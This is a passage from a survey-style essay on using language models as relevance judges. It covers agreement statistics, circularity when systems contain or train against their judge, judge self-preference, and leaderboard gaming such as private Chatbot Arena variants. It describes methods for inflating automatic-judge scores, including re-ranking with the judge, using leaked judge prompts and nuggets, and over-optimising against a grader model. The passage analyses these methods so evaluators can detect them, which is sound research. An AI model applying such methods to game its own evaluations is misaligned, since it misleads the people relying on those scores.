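With the examples that gave its highest precision, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 71 percent of the text that raters had highlighted on the average topic, and 62 percent of what it extracted was highlighted text. Llama often selected most of the article. With one set of examples, it extracted more than half of the text in 81 percent of the 2009 articles. Both models did worse when the relevant text was in several separate places, and Llama had particular trouble with long articles that contained only a short relevant passage.

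These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because two people would not highlight exactly the same sentences either. But if a judge accepts a long article on the history of the Nobel Prize because the subject is right, without finding the paragraph that answers the question, it will also accept a similar article that lacks that paragraph. Asking the judge to quote its evidence is an easy way to catch this, because a person can check a quotation much faster than a whole document.

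Farzi suggests another way to make a judge's reasons visible. The model separately grades how exactly a passage answers the query, how much of the passage is on the subject, whether it addresses the whole query, and whether it provides useful background. A second prompt combines the four grades into one label, and a person can see which grades led to a bad label. Farzi reports that this method improves system rankings and lets smaller models compete with larger ones.

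All the models in these experiments are far weaker than the best of late 2026, which probably make fewer such mistakes. Evaluators still have to measure how often the mistakes occur with the judge and prompt they use. Thomas and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on validity, cite an experiment in which changing one character of a prompt changed models' responses. They point out that correcting a typo in a prompt could therefore make the judge worse.

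### How poor labels can give a good ranking

Despite the low kappas at TREC 2025, the models' labels ranked search engines much as human labels did. Upadhyay and colleagues scored 46 retrieval runs on the 22 requests by nDCG over the first 30 results, once with the raters' labels and once with labels from a group of language models. The two sets of published scores have a rank correlation (tau) of about 0.92.

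As with careless human raters, a language model judge's errors don't change the order of the systems if they affect every system equally. Label agreement reveals little about whether they do, as a small example shows. Three search engines each return 100 results. The judge is very inaccurate, wrongly rejecting 20 percent of the relevant results and wrongly accepting 50 percent of the irrelevant ones. In the last column, engine B's irrelevant results happen to contain many of the query's words, and the judge accepts 70 percent of them instead of 50.

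| | Human accepts | Judge accepts | Judge accepts, with B's results more misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| Engine B | 50 | 65 | 75 |
| Engine C | 40 | 62 | 62 |
| Results with the same label from both | | 65% | 62% |
| Kappa | | 0.30 | 0.23 |

In the middle column, the judge mislabels a third of the results but still ranks the engines in the correct order, so tau is 1. In the last column, its labels are only slightly worse, but B moves from second place to first. An evaluator could hardly predict this from the percentage of matching labels or from kappa, and has to calculate the judge's error rates separately for each engine.

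### How weak systems raise tau

Tau can also be high even when a judge makes serious mistakes about the best systems. If a judge ranks four excellent systems in exactly the reverse of their true order, tau is −1. If we then add weaker systems that are clearly worse than those four and clearly different from one another, the judge ranks the new systems correctly and tau rises, although the top four are still reversed.

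| Weaker systems added | Pairs | Tau | Top-weighted tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 45 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 190 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 46 | 1,225 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The judge ranks the top four systems just as badly in the last row as in the first. With 16 weaker systems, tau is already above 0.9, the level at which researchers commonly treat two rankings as equivalent. A TREC task often has a few strong systems and many weaker ones, because groups submit experimental runs and plain keyword baselines along with their best work.

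The last column is a measure from Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*. To calculate it, start at second place in the judge's ranking and go down. At each rank $i$, count how many of the systems above it really are better, call this $C(i)$, and divide by $i-1$, the number of systems above. Then average over the ranks and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1:

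$$\tau_{ap}=\frac{2}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{C(i)}{i-1}-1$$

A mistake in second place reduces that place's term in the sum to zero, while one system wrongly ranked above fiftieth place lowers the term for fiftieth place by only 1/49. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the ranking, the measure equals ordinary tau on average, so a value below tau suggests that the mistakes are near the top.

Yilmaz and colleagues scored the TREC-8 systems using only judgments on documents that some system had ranked first. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.733 with the official ranking, but the tau was −0.378 for the ten best systems alone and 0.955 for the ten worst. Judging the top six documents from each system raised the overall tau to 0.898, almost the usual threshold, but the tau for the best ten was still 0.156.

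The results were similar for the 46 runs from 2025. The models' labels reversed the human ordering for 41 of the 1,035 pairs of runs. Eleven of those reversals were among the ten runs that the human labels ranked highest, which form only 45 pairs, so tau within the top ten is 0.51. Saha and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with LLM judges in which tau also fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems.

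An overall tau of 0.92 is almost no evidence that the models were right about the leaders. They weren't necessarily wrong, though, because in all eleven pairs the runs were less than 0.02 apart under the human labels. With 22 requests, that gap is too small to trust, whoever does the judging.

The top-weighted measure is better, but the last row of the table shows that enough weak systems will raise it too. It is simpler to report tau for the leading group separately, and to list any pairs that are clearly different under one set of labels and reversed under the other. Thomas and colleagues recommend choosing the statistic to suit the decision. At Microsoft, they check whether a judge picks the better of two results when they want to compare versions of a system, and whether its individual labels are accurate when they want to find out why a search failed.

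### The ceiling argument

Soboroff objects that judging documents is the same task as retrieving them. His objection would hold even if model judges made far fewer mistakes. If a model were the best available judge of relevance, its owner should use it as the search engine.

When a model's labels serve as the truth, a run that lists every document the model accepted, followed by the rest, gets a perfect score. A search engine that is more accurate than the model cannot beat that score, and its disagreements with the model count as errors. Suppose documents d1, d2 and d3 are relevant, but the model accepted d1, d2 and d4. An engine that returns d1, d2 and d3 has made no mistakes, yet its precision is 2/3, while one that returns d1, d2 and d4 scores 3/3.

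Soboroff concludes that a collection labelled by a model can only measure systems worse than that model. A better model will appear worse than the old one, and he says its developers will then discard it.

That last step is slightly too strong. A system that is better than the judge can't get a perfect score, but it can still score higher than other systems, because their answers also differ from the judge's. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions and the judge is right about 90. Systems X and Y make mistakes that are independent of the judge's. System Z was trained to imitate the judge and gives the same answer as the judge on 95 questions.

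| System | Truly correct | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 86 |
| Y | 85 | 78 |
| Z | 87 | 95 |

Although X is better than the judge, the judge still ranks it above Y. The judge goes badly wrong only with Z, which shares its mistakes. The ceiling therefore does more harm when some of the competitors closely resemble the judge, as language models that learned from similar text may.

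Soboroff allows two exceptions. First, a judge can safely grade systems that know less than it does, for example if it has learned from human labels on the test topics. The topic-specific classifiers that Gienapp and colleagues trained are an example. Second, a model can score higher than people on a test if the people taking it did not write the answer key, as with a set of hard mathematics problems.

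### The reply

Thomas and colleagues accept that an evaluation has to be closer to the truth than the systems it measures, but they deny that this rules out language models. Soboroff himself says that human labels set a ceiling in the same way, because a second person's judgments, if submitted as a run, would also score less than perfectly. Parry and colleagues measured that ceiling at an nDCG of about 0.81 on one collection.

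The evaluator can also stay ahead of the systems it judges by using more time, information and money. A search engine has to answer within about a second and gets only a few words from the searcher. A judge can take hours, be given a full description of what the searcher wanted, and cost more per document than any search company could afford for live queries. The same model can therefore be a better judge than search engine, at least until somebody builds the whole judging process into a product.

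Thomas and colleagues' main point is that when a model's labels or rankings differ from those of human raters, the difference shows only that one of the two is wrong. Critics of LLM judges usually treat it as the model's error. To find out whether the model or the raters are wrong, someone has to compare both with the judgment of the person who had the information need. The claim about Bing was based on this comparison, in which the model agreed with searchers more often than the human raters did.

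The argument is sound, but it doesn't always favour the model. In TREC's classic tasks, the rater invented the topic and is the person who had the information need, or the closest substitute for that person. When a model's judgment differs from that rater's, we should presume the model is wrong, though Scholer's work on near-identical documents shows how often such raters contradict themselves.

The 2025 requests were different because a program wrote them, so no real person had wanted those answers. The raters had to interpret the requests, just as the models did. A kappa of 0.21 shows that people and models interpreted them differently, but there is no requester who could say which interpretation was right.

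A chatbot's developer can often run the test that Thomas and colleagues ask for, because it can ask the people who typed the prompts. Suppose 500 users mark whether the answer they got was what they needed, and contractors and an LLM judge then mark the same answers. If the judge matches the users on 74 percent of answers and the contractors match them on 68 percent, the judge is the better stand-in for those users, even if it often disagrees with the contractors. However, someone who asks about a drug interaction can tell whether the answer was clear but usually not whether it was correct, so a pharmacist should check its correctness.

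### When the answer key is too narrow

A physics test from October 2026 is relevant to both arguments. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could search the web and run programs but had no human help, and it got 49 of the 50 final answers right.

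Chandra and colleagues considered using an LLM judge, since the same formula can take many equivalent forms and a program may not recognise them all. They decided against it because the judge would add errors. Instead, they changed the questions so that the answers were numbers. One problem originally asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. The final version specifies the material and two possible masses for the particle, and asks for two numbers.

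Numbers didn't remove every ambiguity. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer could be correct. The grading key accepts the conventions that the models chose. If it had accepted only one convention for each problem, a model that solved every problem but used another convention on those two would have scored 96 percent, the same as a model that actually got two problems wrong.

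Such a key would have set the ceiling that Soboroff describes, even though he exempts this kind of test. His exemption evidently holds only if the key accepts every correct answer and was written by somebody else. The case also supports Thomas and colleagues, because people wrote this key. Keeping language models out of the judging doesn't remove the ceiling, and a disagreement with an expert doesn't prove a mistake.

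Anyone competent in physics can check a disputed calculation, whoever proposed it. They can confirm corrections they failed to find themselves, so an answer key can become more accurate than its authors' own answers. Judgments of relevance, helpfulness and style have no calculation to check. The closest substitute is to ask the person who needed the information to judge again, which changed many labels in Sakai's experiment.

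Soboroff suggests using a language model to follow the human rater and look for mistakes. He warns against asking the rater, "Did you mean 'relevant' instead?", because people tend to trust a computer more than they should. An evaluator could avoid this problem by mixing the disputed documents with some undisputed ones and having the rater judge them all again, without revealing which are which or how the model labeled them. If the rater reverses many more of the disputed labels than the undisputed ones, the model is finding real mistakes.

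## What happens when the judge is also part of the system?

An evaluator can catch a system's mistakes only by using information that the system lacks. TREC's raters, for example, know what they wanted when they wrote the topic. If a search engine or chatbot contains the judge that scores it, or its developers tuned it on that judge's scores, the judge has no such extra information, a problem IR researchers call circularity.

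*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that nobody would accept, in which evaluators treat the top ten results from BM25, the keyword formula, as the relevant documents. BM25 would then have perfect precision over its first ten results, and a better search engine would lose points wherever its results differed from BM25's.

In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues picked documents at random from TREC's pools, labelled them relevant, and scored the systems with these labels. The best systems ranked among the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that systems scored well under the random labels if they returned what many other systems returned, so the best systems lost points for finding relevant documents that the others had missed.

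An LLM judge produces far better labels than BM25 or chance, which makes circularity harder to notice. Building a good judge into a system often improves the system, so its score rises partly because its outputs are better and partly because the same judge is scoring them.

### Re-ranking with the judge at TREC 2024

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that UMBRELA can replace human raters. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disputed this in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, partly on the evidence of two runs that Clarke's team had entered in TREC's 2024 RAG track.

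The team designed the first run to exploit automatic judging. They used GPT-4o, the model behind UMBRELA, to grade and compare passages from their preliminary searches, and put the passages it rated best at the top. This run placed 5th of 75 by UMBRELA's grades but 28th by human ones. For the second run, the team had a language model grade the results of the track's baseline system and sorted them by grade. This moved the baseline from 7th place to 3rd by UMBRELA's grades, with a similar gain, from 9th to 4th, by human ones.

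In the 2025 paper, Dietz and colleagues simulated a track in which every team used the judge this way. They took the 60 best runs, re-ranked each run's results by UMBRELA's grades, and scored the new runs with both UMBRELA and human labels. For the original runs, tau between the UMBRELA and human rankings was 0.84, with 8 percent of pairs in a different order. For the re-ranked runs, tau fell to 0.63, with 18 percent of pairs in a different order, and among the top 20 it was only 0.44. Twelve of the re-ranked runs had an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, which would leave almost nothing to improve, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels.

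The re-ranking had also improved the runs' scores under human labels, so the gain was real and worth having, but UMBRELA could not measure its size. An invented example shows how this happens. A search engine returns 100 passages in no useful order, and people would consider 40 of them good. A judge wrongly rejects 20 percent of the good passages and wrongly accepts 20 percent of the bad ones, so it accepts 32 good and 12 bad. The developer moves these 44 passages to the top. The table gives the expected precision over the first 20 results.

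| Who decides what is relevant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| The judge that did the re-ranking | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Another judge with the same error rates but unrelated errors | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The true gain from re-ranking is 0.33. The judge that did the re-ranking estimates it at 0.56 and can't detect any further improvement. The unrelated judge estimates it at 0.20 because its errors shrink every measured gap, but an evaluator could still use that judge to compare this engine with another.

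The inflated scores are stronger evidence of circularity than the fall in tau. Clarke and Dietz report that tau among the top 20 runs was already 0.51 before any re-ranking, and people had judged only 27 queries. Sorting every run by the same grades also makes the runs more alike, so any two judges would be less likely to agree on their order. The twelve highest-scoring runs were within 0.04 of one another by human labels.

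The simulation is also too favourable to UMBRELA because it gave every run the same help. If only some systems contain the judge, its errors favour those systems and can rank a worse system above a better one, which is how a run that people ranked 28th came 5th.

### What leaked criteria are worth

A system can also benefit from information about how the judge works or what it checks for. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with Crucible, a report-writing system, on 19 requests from a TREC 2024 task. People had written the nuggets for these requests without help from a language model. An automatic judge checked which nuggets each report contained and whether the cited documents supported its sentences. The judge and Crucible both used Meta's Llama 3.3.

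| What Crucible had | Change in the judge's scores |
|---|---|
| The judge's prompt for checking citations | Citation support rose by 18 to 20% |
| The judge's prompt for checking nuggets | Nuggets per sentence rose by 11 to 140%, but total nuggets mostly fell |
| The nuggets | Share of nuggets covered rose by 44 to 59% |
| The nuggets and the prompts | Scores of 0.97 to 0.99 were possible on all four measures |

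Human judgments did not confirm that the reports had improved this much. In the only check, which was informal, the researchers read two reports on one request, the first from ordinary Crucible and the second from a version with both kinds of inside knowledge. They disagreed about which had more relevant facts, though one of them found the second report's citations more trustworthy. A report that covers more of the human nuggets does contain more of what the raters wanted, but Crucible could cover more of them only because it had the list, which it would not have for a new request.

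Results from TREC 2025 suggest that human raters checking citations can tell methods apart when an automatic judge cannot. In one task, scored by an automatic judge, Crucible used the judge's own prompt to remove badly supported sentences, and its citation support rose from 0.83 to 0.99. All the versions that did this scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, where human raters checked citations, the team's methods scored from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks and measures differed, so the gap between these figures isn't a measure of inflation.

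A system can guess the nuggets it will be judged on even if nobody leaks them. Without seeing the human nuggets, Crucible generated one of them, "How much did the court order Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson?" Guessing should be even easier when a language model drafts the nuggets and people only edit them, as in TREC's recent RAG tracks.

Li and colleagues found signs of this in their TREC 2025 experiment, where ten of the runs came from Crucible using Llama. When Llama also wrote the nuggets for the evaluation, these ten runs got inflated scores. The resulting ranking had a tau of only 0.32 with the ranking from human nuggets, compared with 0.73 when Claude wrote the nuggets. They take this as a reason to use different model families for the systems and the evaluation.

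Their other results make the advantage less certain. The Llama and Claude nuggets did equally well overall against a ranking in which people also checked the reports, with a tau of 0.51 each. Claude's did better only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top ranks, scoring 0.38 to Llama's 0.29.

### Judges that favour similar systems

A judge can favour a system it isn't part of. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, had Google's Gemini models grade passages for TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning queries. They scored some rankings that came from language models and others that they built from the official human labels by starting with a perfect ordering and making it slightly worse. The table gives nDCG over the first ten results for the 2019 queries.

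| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect by human labels | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Same, with the third result and the third from last swapped | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Ranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| BM25 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards rankers that use language models. The bias is less clear than they suggest, because the human column is circular too. They built the top two rankings from the same human labels that are used to score them in that column, as in the BM25 example. Labels from a second group of people might also have given the "perfect" ranking a much lower score than the first group's labels do.

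A better test compares two rankings produced without the human labels. On the 2020 queries, a ranker using Google's older FLAN-UL2 model scored 0.72 by human labels and one using Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.70, which is not a significant difference. Labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed the order, giving the FLAN-UL2 ranker 0.92 and the Flash ranker 0.93, and this difference was significant. Such false positives may be common. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) reports an "exceedingly high rate" of them when LLMs supply the labels.

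Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in a sample of 4,000 query-passage pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the rewritten passages no higher than the originals, so Gemini's preference was apparently not for a style of writing. The judge and the rankers seem more likely to make similar decisions about what is relevant.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* by using the same models as rankers and judges. They had eight models from three families, all trained to reorder search results, label passages as relevant or not. These judges matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40 to 50 percent of comparisons, which supports Soboroff's view that ranking and judging are the same task. Every judge tended to give its highest scores to its own ranking.

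That last result is almost true by definition, because a model that sorts passages by its own score puts the ones it accepts at the top. The models' preferences for other models are more informative. The 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA ranked itself first and the 13-billion version second, and the larger one did the reverse. RankLLaMA and an older family, monoT5, also rated each other well above the third family, Rank1, whose models write out their reasoning before they decide. People also scored Rank1 lower than RankLLaMA, but by a smaller margin, and 12 to 29 percent of Rank1's top results had no human label.

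### When the judge wrote the answer

For written answers, it is hard to tell favouritism from merit, because a judge that often picks its own answers may simply write the best ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks outside judges give the same answer.

On one set of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgments, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding which model had written each answer did not prevent this.

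A judge can favour its own answer without recognising it. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will include this error in its answer and later mark the answer as correct, because the judge and the system share the same errors. A rubric does not necessarily prevent this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that found that judges also favour models from their own family when grading with rubrics.

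Self-preference varies in size, and not every judge shows it. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama families gave their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than other judges did, while the Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that grade text about images, found self-preference in all the representative models it tested but relatively little in GPT-4o. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect for each judge rather than subtract a standard correction.

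These comparisons with other judges can also miss part of the problem, because the outside judges may share the error. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even when the models are from different families. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question on one leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random mistakes on questions with four options would have matched a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

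### Training a model against a grader

Re-ranking selects from existing passages, whereas training on a judge's verdicts changes what the system produces. Many developers have a grader model score their language model's answers and then train the language model to get higher scores. This training rewards any answer the grader scores highly, including wrong ones.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect using a large grader model in place of human raters. They trained smaller graders on its judgements, then optimised a language model to score well with them. The smaller graders' scores kept rising, while the large grader's score rose at first and then fell. As with UMBRELA, the early gains were real, but no one could have told from the smaller graders' scores alone when those gains stopped.

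Search companies face the same risk. Balog and colleagues note that Microsoft retrains parts of Bing on labels from a language model. Valence, a company that sells AI coaching and contributed a case study to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, warns that a coaching system trained on its judge's scores might learn to raise those scores without getting better at coaching. Clarke and Dietz predict that today's high correlations between LLM judges and people will decline as developers build such judges into their systems and training data.

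Using human graders doesn't remove the danger, since Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing to people. In either case, the developer needs a second grader that isn't used in training. If the training grader's score rises by ten points and the independent grader's by two, most of the ten-point gain is probably not real. If the independent score starts to fall, training has gone on too long.

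### Holding a judge back

Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving one model family for evaluation and not telling developers which model or prompt the evaluators use. Reserving the model family matters more than secrecy. Clarke's team reached 5th place with a different prompt from UMBRELA's, so a secret prompt helps little if developers use or can guess the model. Even a reserved model may share errors with the systems it judges, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

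Secrecy also makes results harder to check. Balog and colleagues ask researchers to publish the exact model, prompt and settings, which is what a developer would need to tune a system to the judge. *Insider Knowledge* proposes a platform that runs the evaluation without showing its contents to developers, as TREC's Auto-Judge track does. An evaluator without such a platform could publish the judge after the results are in and use a different judge next time.

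### Mixing judge families

Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, note that a judge's bias doesn't average out over more test questions and is often about as large as the differences between models. They rotate the questions among a panel of judges, so each question still needs only one judge. This cancels differences in the judges' average strictness.

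Rotating judges reduces favouritism towards particular systems but does not cancel it. If one of four judges adds eight points to its own family's scores, that family keeps an average advantage of two points. Dietz and colleagues suggest a majority vote that leaves out any judge related to the system. But different systems would then have different panels, and one panel may be stricter than another. Balog and colleagues say that every system in a comparison should have the same judge. An evaluator can satisfy both by comparing each pair of systems using only judges related to neither.

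A panel of judges helps less when its members make the same errors. If three judges are each wrong about 10 percent of answers and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong about 3 percent of the time. If they are always wrong about the same answers, the vote is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the judges' perfect agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is. According to the title of a 2025 paper by Maik Fröbe and colleagues, LLM relevance assessors "Agree With One Another More Than With Human Assessors".

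### Keeping the criteria hidden

Hidden nuggets or rubric items protect an evaluation only if a model can't guess them. Dietz and colleagues suggest having a language model try to predict the hidden items, then scoring the systems with the predicted list to see how the ranking changes. If a model can guess most of the list, people should write less obvious items, but they shouldn't make up obscure ones, since a good answer needs the obvious facts too.

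In another case study in the same paper, the design company Canva gives the evaluator knowledge that the search engine lacks. A language model invents a document, some similar documents, and a query that a user might type to find the first one again. The right answer is certain because the evaluator created it, so no judge has to decide what is relevant. The search engine Canva tested contained no language model, and Canva later confirmed improvements with real users. The method only covers searches for one particular document, much like Cleverdon's first experiment.

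### Fresh human labels

New labels from people, which exposed the problem at TREC 2024, are the most dependable safeguard. But the number of labels needed is hardest to reduce where circularity is worst. If a system has already used the judge to filter its output, the judge accepts everything that is left, and prediction-powered inference can't lower that number. In the example with 100 passages, people would reject 27 percent of the re-ranked results and the judge would reject none, so estimating that 27 percent takes as many human labels as it would without a judge.

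With a small budget, an evaluator can use the judge to discard weak versions of a system and save the human labels for the finalists. Balog and colleagues recommend much the same division of work. The finalists that humans label should include some that contain the judge or a close relative and some that don't. If the judge's scores exceed the human ones by 0.25 for the first group and 0.05 for the second, the judge can't rank the two groups against each other.

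### Checking that people really check

People who review a model's labels may change them too little, as the raters who edited GPT-4o's nuggets may have done. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to go along with a model's answer even when it was clearly wrong. This makes it hard to interpret Upadhyay's finding that human help added little to UMBRELA's labels, because the labels may have needed little correction or the reviewers may have left errors in place.

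Dietz and colleagues propose planting wrong labels among a model's labels and rewarding raters who find them. Suppose a rater reviews 200 labels, including 20 planted errors. The rater catches 15 of the planted errors and corrects 12 of the other 180 labels. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, those 12 are about three quarters of the real errors, and roughly four remain.

A model's real errors are probably harder to spot than labels flipped at random, which may be absurd. The model's mistakes tend to be plausible, such as accepting a passage that uses all the right words but never answers the question. The planted errors should therefore be mistakes the model has actually made. Finding them requires somebody to label some passages first, without seeing the model's labels.

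## How do public benchmarks get gamed or worn out?

When people badly want to win a benchmark, its scores tend to become less informative over time, even if the judge is accurate and independent. A high place on a public leaderboard brings publications, customers and investment.

Companies sometimes manipulate a score, for example by entering a specially tuned model and advertising its result as the ordinary product's. Honest researchers can also overfit to a test. They keep each change that raises the score, and after enough rounds they have kept some that help only on those questions. Test questions can leak into training data too, often by accident.

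Manipulation, accidental leaks and overfitting all inflate leaderboard scores, but they need different remedies. Penalties deter manipulation but don't prevent accidental leaks. New questions help against overfitting and leaks, but not against a company that enters one model and releases another.

### Gains that did not add up

Published results can also mislead when nobody has misused the test, because researchers choose which systems to compare their own with. Between 1998 and 2008, dozens of papers reported improvements on TREC collections, many of them statistically significant. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues compared the scores and found little evidence that search had improved. The baselines (the systems that researchers tried to beat) were often worse than the median system from the original TREC.

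Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues report in *Relative Significance is Insufficient* that 108 papers used 83 different test collections, mostly made by splitting or combining 11 original ones, so few results were comparable. On the TREC-7 collection, Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, beat all but four of the results published after its release. Scores on one web search task did rise over the years, so the tests could detect progress when it occurred.

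A method can produce a real gain over a weak baseline and still not improve a good system. Suppose a plain search engine scores 0.20. One team adds synonyms to the query, another adds words from the top results, and each reaches 0.23. If both methods find the same extra documents, an engine that uses both still scores 0.23, and an engine that already found those documents gains nothing from either.

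Lin (2018) complained that search researchers still picked convenient points of comparison, while in neighbouring fields each new paper copied the best known results into its own table. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, checked this on 109 papers that used a collection from TREC 2004 and found that the highest score dated from 2009. In a third of the papers, the baseline was below the median TREC run. In 60 percent, even the best new result was below that of a free toolkit with default settings.

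Yang and colleagues then applied five neural models to the results of a well-tuned keyword system. Only one, DRMM, improved them significantly, raising mean average precision from 0.303 to 0.315. DRMM's inventors had reported a gain twice as large, from 0.255 to 0.279, over a baseline close to the TREC median.

This finding came from models with little training data, so it did not prove that neural search was a dead end. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes it as a result about limited data and reports that another team confirmed it with different software. The demand for strong baselines had exposed doubtful gains, but it did not hold back a real one. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, soon produced a large improvement in search. *MS MARCO* (2021) records that many groups reproduced it, and Lin took back the criticism.

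People who work with language models can make the same mistake by testing a new prompting method against a carelessly written prompt, or a new model against a rival on its default settings. It helps to put as much effort into tuning the baseline as into tuning the new system.

### A contest that never closes

A public leaderboard makes weak baselines harder to hide, because everyone can see the best score. It also makes overfitting easier. At TREC, teams submit by a deadline, before seeing any scores. A leaderboard accepts entries all year and publishes scores promptly, and each one reveals something about the hidden labels.

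Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, describe running two such leaderboards for MS MARCO, a large collection of Bing queries that Microsoft released for training neural search engines. The test queries were public, but only the organisers had the labels. By April 2022 they had processed 277 entries. They had seen some of the practices in the table below and feared others.

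| Practice | The organisers' answer |
|---|---|
| Submitting many slight variants and reporting the best | At most two entries in 30 days, and none that differ only in small details such as the random seed |
| Blending the leading entries into one system | Past entries stay encrypted, so nobody can reuse them |
| Entering under an obscure name and claiming the result only if it is good | Every team must identify itself, though its name can stay off the leaderboard for up to nine months while a paper is under review |

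A whole field can overfit to a benchmark without any team behaving badly. If the leading team publishes its code, ten others can rerun it with small changes. One of them scores higher by luck and becomes the new leader, and the next ten start from that team's code. Lin and colleagues point out that sharing code, which scientists normally encourage, makes this easier.

They saw no alarming signs in the scores and cite an analysis in which the ranking stayed stable when researchers redrew the test queries at random. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because every redrawn set comes from the queries that the entrants had been tuning on. The analysis can detect luck in the choice of queries, but little of any overfitting to the whole set.

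New questions give a better test. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two widely used image recognition benchmarks by following the original procedures. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent, but systems that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures rather than years of reuse. Search collections may be less robust, since some heavily tuned systems fell in the ranking under Parry's new labels. Lin and colleagues discussed replacing their hidden queries every three months but had not done so.

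### How TREC discourages gaming

TREC's timetable leaves little opportunity to overfit. In its 2025 *Million LLMs Track*, on choosing among language models, teams received the test queries on September 5 and could submit at most five runs by September 21. They learned their results in October. In TREC's classic procedure, the labels don't exist at the deadline, because raters judge what the teams have submitted. TREC issues new topics the next year. Researchers can keep using the old ones, but Lin and colleagues note that readers give such later results less weight.

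TREC also reduces the reward for winning. TREC's 2026 *Call for Participation* forbids advertising claims based on the results. Participants sign an agreement not to make such claims, and TREC may exclude those who break it. NIST publishes every run it receives, so a team cannot submit five runs and show only the best.

Some of these customs would not suit language models. Lin and colleagues say a model can be obsolete in six months, so a yearly test is slow. Companies enter commercial leaderboards largely for publicity, and many would probably leave if they couldn't advertise their rank. The custom of publishing every score would be easier to adopt, but the best-known leaderboard for language models doesn't follow it.

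### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could enter unreleased models in Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, under anonymous names, see how each scored, and withdraw the ones they chose not to keep. Arena looks hard to overfit because visitors bring their own questions. The paper examined records of 2 million comparisons between 243 models. It counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from university laboratories. Many of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

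Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. According to The Decoder, the operators had also said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found this answer disappointing, because a company can look at all the scores before it decides what to release.

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 made the problem widely known. Its announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which was not the version people could download. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to suit human preferences, and they tested the public version as well. The advertised version had ranked second. According to a reader's comment in Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*,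 the public version ranked 32nd.

The rules did not forbid customised entries, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But readers were not told that the score did not apply to the model they could download. Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank was misled, whether or not this was cheating.

### Why the best of several equal variants scores too high

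Private testing inflates scores even if a company's variants are all equally good, as in the earlier example of a developer choosing among 30 versions. When two models are well matched, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points on Arena's scale. After 1,000 votes, the standard error of a win rate is $0.5/\sqrt{1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points, which is about 11 points on the scale.

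For a rough idea of the effect, suppose that luck either adds 11 points to a variant's score or subtracts 11, with equal probability. One variant gains nothing on average. If there are two, at least one is lucky in three of the four possible outcomes, so the better score is on average

$$\frac{3\times 11-11}{4}=5.5$$

points too high. The next table repeats the calculation with normally distributed errors.

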